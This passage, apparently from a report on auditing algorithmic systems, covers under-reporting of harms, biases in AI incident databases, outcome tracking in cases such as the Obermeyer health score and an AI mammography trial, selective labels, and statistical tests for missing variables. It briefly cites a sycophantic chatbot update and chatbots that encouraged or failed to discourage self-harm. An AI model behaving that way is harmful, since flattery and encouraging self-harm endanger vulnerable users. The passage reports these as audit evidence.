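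Sleep medicine was the second-largest theme, at 17.2%, apparently because one sleep specialist sent many comments. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the software is especially bad at sleep medicine. Counting the doctors who raised each problem would have revealed this quickly. But a rare problem may affect only one specialist's patients, so an auditor who discards every report with a single source could also discard evidence of the missing variable.

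Free text can also reveal a trend that nobody thought to put on a form. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using software that finds themes without a preset list. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming emotionally attached to it, began to increase soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers' monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update. They developed it after these events, so a harder test would be whether it detects the next unexpected trend. A post about attachment is not necessarily a complaint, and an auditor would still have to find out whether the person was harmed.

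### Who reports and who does not

In the study of medical notes, 415 of the 470 doctors sent no comments. Some may have had no problems, and others may have corrected the notes without reporting the errors.

Differences in reporting can be large even when a problem is easy to see. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) examined more than a million reports from residents of New York and Chicago about problems such as fallen trees. Some neighbourhoods reported the same type of incident three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

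Differences of this size could make the test for over-representation give the wrong result. A group that files three times as many reports per harmful event as average can send 1.75 times its expected share of reports even though its risk is below average. The opposite error is more troubling for an auditor, because the test would miss a group that has twice the average risk but files half as many reports per harmful event, and so sends exactly its expected share.

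Some people cannot report a system's errors because they never learn that it was used to assess them. Even in New York City, which requires employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools, few employers have published notices. Others know about the system but not that its result was wrong. Arkansas residents who lost hours of home care could compare their new hours with their old ones, but people who joined the programme later had no earlier figure to compare.

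Some affected people depend on others to speak for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator. Aggregated reporting could include reports from relatives and carers, but they may not know what a child has told a chatbot.

People may also submit false reports, by mistake or as part of an organised campaign. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give a second formula that takes this into account. Let $\gamma_T$ be the reporting rate among harmed members of a group and $\gamma_F$ the rate among its unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. The share of the group that suffered harm is

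$$\frac{\mu_G/\mu_G^0 - \gamma_F}{\gamma_T - \gamma_F}.$$

Suppose the group sends 1.5 times its expected share of reports. If $\gamma_T$ is 2 and $\gamma_F$ is 1, half its members suffered harm. If $\gamma_F$ is 1.5 instead, none did. The administrator cannot determine these rates from the reports alone, but could investigate a random sample of reports and survey people who did not complain.

### Trends in harm and trends in attention

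Another problem with incident databases is that their counts rise and fall with news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on an incident count: how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

They apply this to US conversations in which people seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that people had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12 over the same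 period, so someone looking only at the database could easily conclude that each conversation had become more dangerous.

The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell, and a 32% probability that the data support no classification.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct incident counts for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention. They chose self-driving cars as a test because California requires companies to report every collision during testing on public roads. The AI Incident Database held only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days and no incidents in 57% of months. The researchers concluded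 that statistical corrections were not enough on their own and that experts should interpret the results.

They also describe how attention can generate more attention. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

Attention can also fade while a problem grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. On the ChatGPT forum, posts about programming became less common even as ChatGPT gained users, perhaps because using it for programming no longer seemed worth mentioning. Databases built on media reports also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents.

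Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms far more often than slow ones. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No one can afford to sue and no journalist investigates, so the lender may eventually replace the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

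## Tracking what happened after the decision

Outcome tracking means following cases after a system's decision to see what happened to the people involved. It can reveal harms that nobody reports, because the auditor looks up every case, or a random sample, instead of waiting for complaints. In the home-care example, hospital admissions pointed to a problem even though the software had passed every test on its inputs and outputs.

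### How to follow a case

The auditor first needs an outcome independent of the system's target. If developers trained home-care software to reproduce the hours that nurses used to award, comparing its output with those hours tests only how well it copies the nurses. Hospital admissions are a better outcome to track because they do not depend on anyone's opinion about hours.

The auditor then links those outcomes to past decisions, for example by matching the agency's files to hospital records using names and dates of birth. The auditor also follows the cases long enough for harm to appear. A missed dose of insulin can put someone in hospital within days, but too little help with walking may not lead to a fall for months.

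The hardest step is working out what would have happened under a different decision. Let $D$ be 1 if a person gets the help in question and 0 if not. Let $Y(1)$ be the person's outcome with the help and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. The records contain

$$Y = D\,Y(1) + (1-D)\,Y(0),$$

so they hold only one of the two outcomes for each person. To estimate the other, the auditor needs similar people who got the opposite decision. Random assignment gives the safest comparison, because randomly formed groups differ only by chance, even in facts that nobody recorded. Without it, an auditor might compare people just above and just below a cut-off, or the years before and after an organisation adopted the system. Both comparisons can go wrong if something else changed at the same point.

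### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known outside audits of an algorithm, relied heavily on outcome data. It examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

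The score predicted patients' health costs, and it did so well. Black patients with scores in the top 5% went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year, and White patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs by race would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from the hospital's health records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the lower spending, including transport,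 the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation. Using a threshold at the 97th percentile, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These percentages describe the makeup of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients who would get help.

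Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues' own experiments with new targets had smaller effects. They trained three models on the hospital's data and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicted | Black share of selected patients | Selected patients' share of all costs | Selected patients' share of all active chronic illnesses |
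|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below 46.5%. The simulation used race and actual illness to choose whom to swap, while the new models had to predict illness from the previous year's claims without using race.

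Doctors made the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but they corrected it only slightly. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most illness would have given 26.9%.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

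This audit succeeded largely because the researchers had health data that the score did not use as its target. They also knew the score's inputs and target, so they could explain the gap as well as measure it. They worked with a hospital that used the software, and they had no contact with its maker until they had finished. They also checked that the care programme had not greatly improved participants' health, since that would have made accurate scores look too high.

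Race was in the hospital's records, which made the comparison possible. A White patient who rarely sees a doctor because the nearest clinic is far away could also get too low a score, and a comparison by race would not reveal why. The health data have a related weakness because they count only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the real gap was larger than the difference between 4.8 and 3.8.

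### Cancers that appear between screenings

In breast screening, a cancer may be discovered only after everyone has agreed that the image is clear. If the radiologists see nothing suspicious, the woman goes home without a biopsy and her record shows no cancer. Another radiologist looking at the same image could catch a tumour that they overlooked, but not one that the image doesn't show. A diagnosis several months later can reveal either kind of miss.

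In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. For half the women, AI software helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two of them read each image. For the other half, two radiologists read every image without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Swedish women usually get a screening invitation every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

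Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so they aren't misses. But random assignment should spread those tumours evenly between the groups, so a difference in interval cancers too large to be chance would have to come from how the images were read.

The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a difference of 12% that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

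Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the known cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a significant difference. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Working backwards from these percentages gives about 338 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the other group.

Most of the improvement in the detection rate therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its detection rate would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have made the woman ill. The detection rate counts both as successes, which is a good reason to make interval cancers the main outcome even though they are few.

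Because events are so rare, researchers would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. That is about 11 times as many as in the Swedish trial.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Without random assignment, outcome data can lead to wrong conclusions. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

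Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. In the notation above, the records held $Y(1)$, their outcome with intensive care, but the hospital's decision depended on $Y(0)$, their outcome at home.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on such records would predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and recommend sending them home, because that is well below the average of about 11% in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed. An auditor who checked the prediction against the hospital's records would find that 5% of these patients had died.

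More accurate models would not have solved this. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the neural networks for use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they could not read the networks well enough to find others like it. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one number.

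The researchers noticed the problem because one method produced rules that people could read, and anyone with medical knowledge would find this rule suspicious. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors explained it by suggesting that patients with asthma probably also sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing. This was the doctors' expert judgement, and the project had not measured it.

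Access to the model was more useful here than it would have been with NarxCare, because asthma was one of the recorded inputs. A counterfactual test would also have worked, since adding asthma to a patient's file would have lowered the predicted risk. But the auditor would still have needed to know that the risk should rise.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before removing either pattern. Recording each patient's treatment would help, but not much if almost every patient with asthma went to intensive care, because there would be very few asthma patients treated elsewhere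 for comparison. Sending a random half of the asthma patients home would settle the question, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to get better data is usually unethical.

### Selective labels

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes. In bail cases, judges use risk scores that predict whether defendants will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining a defendant hides both outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a closely related problem in medicine,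 where doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, has long been called "verification bias".

Suppose 1,000 people with identical files apply for a loan. Half have secure jobs, and 10% of them would default. The other half are about to lose their jobs, and 40% of them would default. The form does not ask about job security, but a loan officer who interviews the applicants often finds out.

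| Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Rejected | Defaults if approved instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| About to lose job | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 550 | 85 | 450 | 165 |
| Default rate | | 15.5% | | 36.7% |

The lender's records contain only the 550 approved loans, and nobody sees the last column. Software trained on those records predicts a default rate of 15.5% for this file, and an auditor who checks the prediction against past loans finds it accurate. If the lender then replaces the officer with the software and approves everyone with this file, 25% of them will default.

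An auditor who assumes nothing about the rejected applicants can say only that the overall default rate is between 8.5%, if none of them would have defaulted, and 53.5%, if all of them would have. This problem arises because the officer knew something that was not in the file. If the officer had chosen 550 of these applicants at random, about 25% of the approved loans would have defaulted, and the auditor could have gotten the right answer from the records.

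*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges, who may know facts that the recorded data lack. Its methods can give a single estimate only under two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded information, the chance of seeing an outcome must not depend on what the outcome is, and every kind of case must have some chance of being seen. The loan officer's interviews violate the first assumption.

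The second assumption often fails too. Standard corrections for biased samples give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If officers reject everyone with a certain kind of file, no approved applicants with that kind of file exist to be given more weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail even when the records contain every relevant fact. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the added outcomes will repeat it.

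Retraining only on accepted cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the system accepts only people who turn out well, so its new data never contain a failure. Repeated retraining can then leave the model arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would support.

The most direct remedy is to make random exceptions. If the lender approved 100 randomly chosen applicants from the rejected group, about 37 would default, and the auditor would learn that the officer had been rejecting riskier people. The lender would lose money on those 37 defaults, and the borrowers would suffer too. A judge could hardly release a random sample of dangerous defendants for the same purpose.

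A cheaper method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues developed in 2017, uses differences between decision-makers. If a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer sees a similar mix of people. An officer who approves 95% of applicants leaves only 5% of the outcomes missing, so the auditor can determine the overall default rate to within five percentage points. This does not work if every officer is strict.

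After some decisions, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Doctors may withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because the patient seems unlikely to recover, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates these patients from those whose outcomes are clear, and evaluates predictions for the uncertain group against experts' estimates of whether each patient would have recovered. The estimates are imperfect, but counting every such death as a correct prediction would be worse, because an overly pessimistic model would look accurate.

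A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool developed elsewhere may also struggle to judge how well it will work, because the hospital's patients differ from those in the test data and only some of those earlier patients had the definitive test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to estimate such a tool's performance before the hospital starts using it. In experiments that included real healthcare data, the estimates were more reliable than those from methods that correct for only one of these two problems.

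### Waiting, paying and matching records

Outcomes often become known too late to protect the first people affected. The first woman joined the Swedish mammography trial in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A company can replace its software several times in that period. An auditor can measure an earlier sign instead, such as night-time calls rather than hospital admissions, but then has to show that the sign predicts the harm.

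Following people also costs money, especially if the harm is rare or researchers have to contact each person. Using existing records is cheaper, but the records of how a system was used and of what happened afterwards may be held by different organizations. A chatbot company can see that a user asked about fasting, but not that the user went to hospital a week later with a bleeding ulcer. The hospital's staff know about the ulcer but may never ask about the chatbot. Barcelona's employment service, whose shortlists Galdón-Clavell audited, does not systematically collect data on outcomes after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

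Even when two organisations agree to share records, matching those records can fail more often for some people than others. In one version of the home-care example, group A had 90 hospital admissions and group B had 60. Suppose the auditor can match 95% of group B's admissions to the agency's files but only 70% of group A's, perhaps because people in group A move more often or have names that clerks spell in different ways. The auditor then sees 63 admissions in group A and 57 in group B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Migrants without a national identity number, whom the Latin American child-risk system probably overlooked, would also be hard to match across records.

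Matching records requires names, birth dates and other details that privacy law protects. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, so they released artificial data with their code. Other researchers can use these to check how the calculations work, but Zaccour and colleagues found that artificial data can hide a racial gap. A hospital could instead do the matching itself and give the auditor a table of totals.

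### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory. It classifies AI systems used in employment, among others, as high-risk. Once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu say this includes identifying the affected groups and arranging redress.

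These rules do not apply yet. Galdón-Clavell reports that a May 2026 agreement to simplify EU legislation moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu think regulators should use the delay to improve the assessments. They want auditors to name the proxies a system uses and explain why those proxies represent its social goal.

The maker of the US health score could have monitored its predictions for years and found them accurate, because it would naturally have compared them with costs. Article 72 also makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but the provider may not have data on outcomes. The company behind a hiring platform, for example, may not know who got the job or how well they did it, and would have to get that information from employers.

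## Statistical tests for information the system lacks

Auditors can learn more from outcome records when experts with other sources of information judged the same cases. If doctors can reliably tell which of two patients with identical files will get worse, the files must lack something relevant. An auditor can detect this gap without measuring the missing variable or even knowing what it is.

### Swapping decisions between identical cases

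Alur and colleagues built a test on this idea. For each past case, the auditor needs the recorded inputs $X$, the expert's decision $\hat Y$ and the outcome $Y$. The test tries to reject the hypothesis that, among cases with the same inputs, the decision carries no information about the outcome:

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X .$$

The auditor first finds pairs of cases with identical inputs. For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two decisions but leaves the outcomes in place. The auditor then counts the errors in the altered data and repeats the procedure 1,000 times.

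If the experts used only the recorded inputs and random judgment, the two decisions in a pair could just as easily have been swapped, so the real data should look like a typical altered version. If the real data contain fewer errors than almost all the altered versions, the experts probably used information that the inputs lack. The p-value is roughly the share of altered versions with no more errors than the real data.

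Suppose a doctor hospitalises one patient in a pair, who needs urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the decisions would create two errors, a dangerous discharge and a needless hospital stay. If only the patient sent home had needed treatment, swapping would remove two errors. If both patients recovered, or the doctor hospitalised both, swapping would not change the number of errors. So only pairs that differ in both decision and outcome count, and in those pairs a doctor with no extra knowledge would be right about half the time.

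### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and liver disease. The score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient's electronic record may not list them either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

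The researchers treated each decision to hospitalise as a prediction of a bad outcome. They defined a bad outcome as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one.

| Rule | Patients hospitalised | Accuracy | Share of bad-outcome patients hospitalised | Share of other patients sent home |
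|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Hospitalise if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than a simple threshold on the score. Yet when their decisions were swapped within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 42 swaps raised the error, two lowered it and 956 made no difference. The reported p-value is below 0.001, which is as low as a test with 1,000 altered datasets can give. If each of the 44 swaps that changed the error had been equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of a split at least this favourable to the doctors would have been less than one in ten billion.

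Both results can hold because accuracy counts a needless hospital stay as heavily as a dangerous discharge. The doctors hospitalised most patients to avoid dangerous discharges, which lowered their accuracy. Swapping decisions leaves the number of hospitalised patients unchanged, so the test doesn't penalise the doctors' caution. It measures only whether they chose the right patient from each pair.

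Experts can also know more than an algorithm but make poor use of what they know. Suppose an outcome equals $X + U$, where $X$ is 8 and $U$ is either 1 or −1. An algorithm that has only $X$ predicts 8 and is off by 1. An expert who has both numbers but counts any positive number as 1 and any negative number as −1 predicts 2 or 0 and is off by 7. The algorithm is far more accurate, but only the expert can tell which cases will have the higher outcome.

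The low p-value leaves open another explanation for the 42 pairs. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome. If specialists sometimes treat patients who would have recovered at home, hospitalised patients will have more bad outcomes even if the emergency doctors chose them at random. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor usually decides on the treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. They could see only returns to the same hospital system, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

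### Where the test falls short

The test does not identify the missing variable. The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, noticed that a patient looked pale, or read an old note. To find out what it was, the auditor would have to interview the doctors or read the files, and the 44 pairs that counted would be a good place to start.

The test also detects only information that experts use. If nurses never ask home-care recipients about their nights, an auditor cannot learn from the nurses' decisions that some people wake up confused. After 2016, nurses in Arkansas no longer set the hours of home care, so an auditor would have had no expert decisions to swap.

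Selective labels can also hide outcomes, and a good decision can change them. Suppose nurses give 50 hours of care to everyone who wakes up confused and 30 hours to everyone else, and that this is exactly enough for both groups. If 5% of each group then go into hospital, the nurses' decisions will have no relation to hospital admissions. The test would find nothing, even though the nurses knew what the form left out. The test would be similarly hard to apply to child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, because an investigation can affect whether a child enters foster care.

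The most common obstacle is a shortage of identical cases. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients and sorted 2,893 of them by the nine inputs into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. If the inputs were text or images, almost no cases would be identical.

An auditor can pair similar cases instead, but small differences within pairs add up. Suppose the recorded inputs make one arrangement of the two decisions in each pair 51% likely instead of 50%. With 100 such pairs, a test designed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time is guaranteed only to keep its false alarm rate below about 70%, though the true rate may be much lower.

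Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose grouping cases that look alike to a chosen class of algorithms, even if their inputs differ. A group $S$ qualifies if, for every algorithm $f$ in the class,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. In other words, none of these algorithms can predict much about who within the group will have the outcome. If the experts' decisions still can, the experts have something to add.

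For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose small decision trees as the class, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. Doctors' decisions still carried information about outcomes within these groups. But on 724 patients set aside for testing, adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

The wider version of the test can also detect something other than a missing variable. Alur and colleagues compared radiologists with eight models from an earlier public competition on 500 chest X-rays. All eight models predicted a partly or fully collapsed lung in the same 148 patients. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, according to a panel of other radiologists. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106.

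That radiologist could tell apart patients whom none of the eight models could distinguish. But the radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from something in the images that the models didn't use. An auditor has to check what the experts could see before concluding that an input is missing.

### Knowledge that does not change the decision

The same radiologist was right about 107 of the 148 patients, and the models were right about 106, so extra knowledge can evidently make little difference to the number of correct answers. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object more broadly, in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, that an expert's extra knowledge is worth consulting only if it would change what someone does.

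Suppose 100 patients have the same nine inputs and 20 of them will have a dangerous bleed. A doctor examines them and judges 50 to be at higher risk and 50 at lower risk. In the higher-risk group 15 will bleed, and in the lower-risk group five will. Using these judgements lowers the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.16 to 0.15. If the doctor hospitalised only the higher-risk patients, the swap test would detect the extra knowledge, given enough cases. In 100 pairs with one patient hospitalised and one sent home, swapping the two decisions would raise the error in about 27 pairs and lower it in about seven.

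If a needless hospital stay does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous discharge does $c$ units, hospitalising a patient makes sense when the risk of a bleed is above $1/(1+c)$.

| Cost of a dangerous discharge | Hospitalise if risk is above | Total cost if all 100 are hospitalised | Total cost if the hospital follows the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 80 | 85 |
| 6 | 14.3% | 80 | 65 |

If a dangerous discharge counts as a loss of 10, even the lower-risk patients, whose risk is 10%, should stay in hospital, so the doctor's opinion improves the prediction but should not change anyone's treatment. If the loss is 6, the lower-risk patients should go home, and using the doctor's opinion reduces the total loss by 15.

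Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity "boundary regret". Let $a_x$ be the action that looks best on the model's prediction alone, $h$ the expert's opinion, and $r_a$ the benefit of action $a$. Then

$$BR(x,h) = \max_a E[r_a \mid x, h] - E[r_{a_x} \mid x, h].$$

Boundary regret is how much better the best action is than $a_x$ once the expert's opinion is known. Shah and colleagues prove that its average equals the value of consulting the expert. In the example with a cost of 6, hospitalising a lower-risk patient costs 0.9 on average and discharging one costs 0.6, so the boundary regret is 0.3 for these patients and zero for higher-risk ones. The average is 0.15 per patient, or 15 per 100.

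The researchers also tested the idea on chest X-rays, using one model, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The radiologists' opinions improved the model's predictions considerably. The researchers then looked at the 10% of cases in which the model and radiologist disagreed most. When false alarms and missed illness were weighted equally, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2% of these cases. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as missed illness, that share rose to 97.4%, although the radiologists' information had not changed.

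This matters to a hospital whose radiologists can check only some of its X-rays. When they could check 10% and false alarms counted the same as misses, choosing cases by boundary regret gained about twice as much as choosing those where the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction most. When false alarms counted more than misses, no method gained much.

The objection identifies a real limit of the swap test. Alur and colleagues point out that their emergency-room result stays the same however the two kinds of error are weighted, because each swap that matters creates or removes one of each. This makes the evidence of extra knowledge more robust, but it also means the test cannot show whether that knowledge is worth acting on.

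An auditor looking for a missing variable still has good reason to run the test, because an expert's yes or no may reflect the missing fact only loosely. Suppose 25 of the 100 patients take blood thinners, and 14 of these will bleed, compared with six of the other 75. If the form recorded blood thinners, the hospital could send the other 75 home, with an 8% risk of bleeding. Even with a dangerous discharge costing 10, this would reduce the total cost from 80 to 71, although the doctor's overall impression didn't reduce it.

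Shah and colleagues also assume a fixed list of actions, but a home-care agency that learned about night-time confusion might add a night visit that was not on the list. Their method requires someone to set the costs, and they warn that if those costs are wrong or disputed, it can steer human review away from people who need it.

### How strong a missing variable would have to be

Auditors often have no expert decisions to test, or have already found a gap between groups and face the objection that a missing variable explains it. In either case, they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a variable would have to be to overturn the finding.

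Byun and colleagues asked whether Covid patients who would have died without Paxlovid were equally likely to get it, whatever their race. They estimated patients' untreated risk from records that predate the drug, assuming that patients with the same recorded characteristics faced the same untreated risk before and after it arrived. That assumption could be wrong if a new variant or wider vaccination changed the risk.

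Simple arithmetic sometimes gives a useful answer no matter how strong the missing variable's effect is. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most ten of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors must have treated between 40 and 50 of the 90, or 44% to 56%.

With Paxlovid this did not work, because deaths were rare and treatment was more common than death. If ten of 1,000 patients would die and doctors treat 100, the 100 could include all ten or none of them. To learn anything, Byun and colleagues had to limit the strength of the missing variable. Let $D = 1$ if a patient gets the drug, and $Y(0) = 1$ if the patient would die without it. They assumed that, among patients with the same records,

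$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{P(D=1 \mid Y(0)=0, X)}{P(D=1 \mid Y(0)=1, X)} \le \gamma .$$

If $\gamma = 1$, doctors either had no information about who would die beyond what the records contain, or had some and did not act on it. If $\gamma = 1.1$, patients who would die could be up to 10% more likely to get the drug than similar patients who would survive, or the reverse.

When deaths are rare, the treatment rate among those who would die lies roughly between the group's overall rate divided by $\gamma$ and that rate multiplied by $\gamma$. Suppose doctors treat 10% of one group and 13% of another, and the two groups' records are otherwise alike. At $\gamma = 1.1$, the ranges are 9.1% to 11% and 11.8% to 14.3%, which do not overlap, so some difference between the groups remains. The ranges meet at about $\gamma = 1.14$, so a missing variable of that strength could explain the whole difference.

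Byun and colleagues analyzed outpatients eligible for Paxlovid in a US database of more than seven million confirmed Covid patients. Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get the drug than comparable White patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.11. For Black and Asian patients, the gap persisted for any $\gamma$ up to 1.21.

To judge whether 1.11 is large, the researchers calculated a comparable ratio for diabetes, a recorded illness that raises the risk of severe Covid. They predicted each patient's chance of treatment with and without diabetes, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. The ratio never exceeded 1.09. An unmeasured factor could therefore explain away the disparities only if it influenced treatment more than diabetes did.

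For Black and White patients, 1.09 and 1.11 are close. A patient's financial means, which the researchers mention as a factor that records may lack, could plausibly matter more than diabetes. Because the ranges describe the worst case, a stronger factor would make it possible that the gap was illusory but would not prove it.

Auditors could also apply the same calculation to systems that pass. If doctors treat 10% of both groups, then at $\gamma = 1.1$ the treatment rate among patients who would die could be 9.1% in one group and 11% in the other. An auditor who finds equal rates has no more protection from missing variables than one who finds a gap, although audit reports rarely present a pass this way.

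### Fairness measures and the choice of strength

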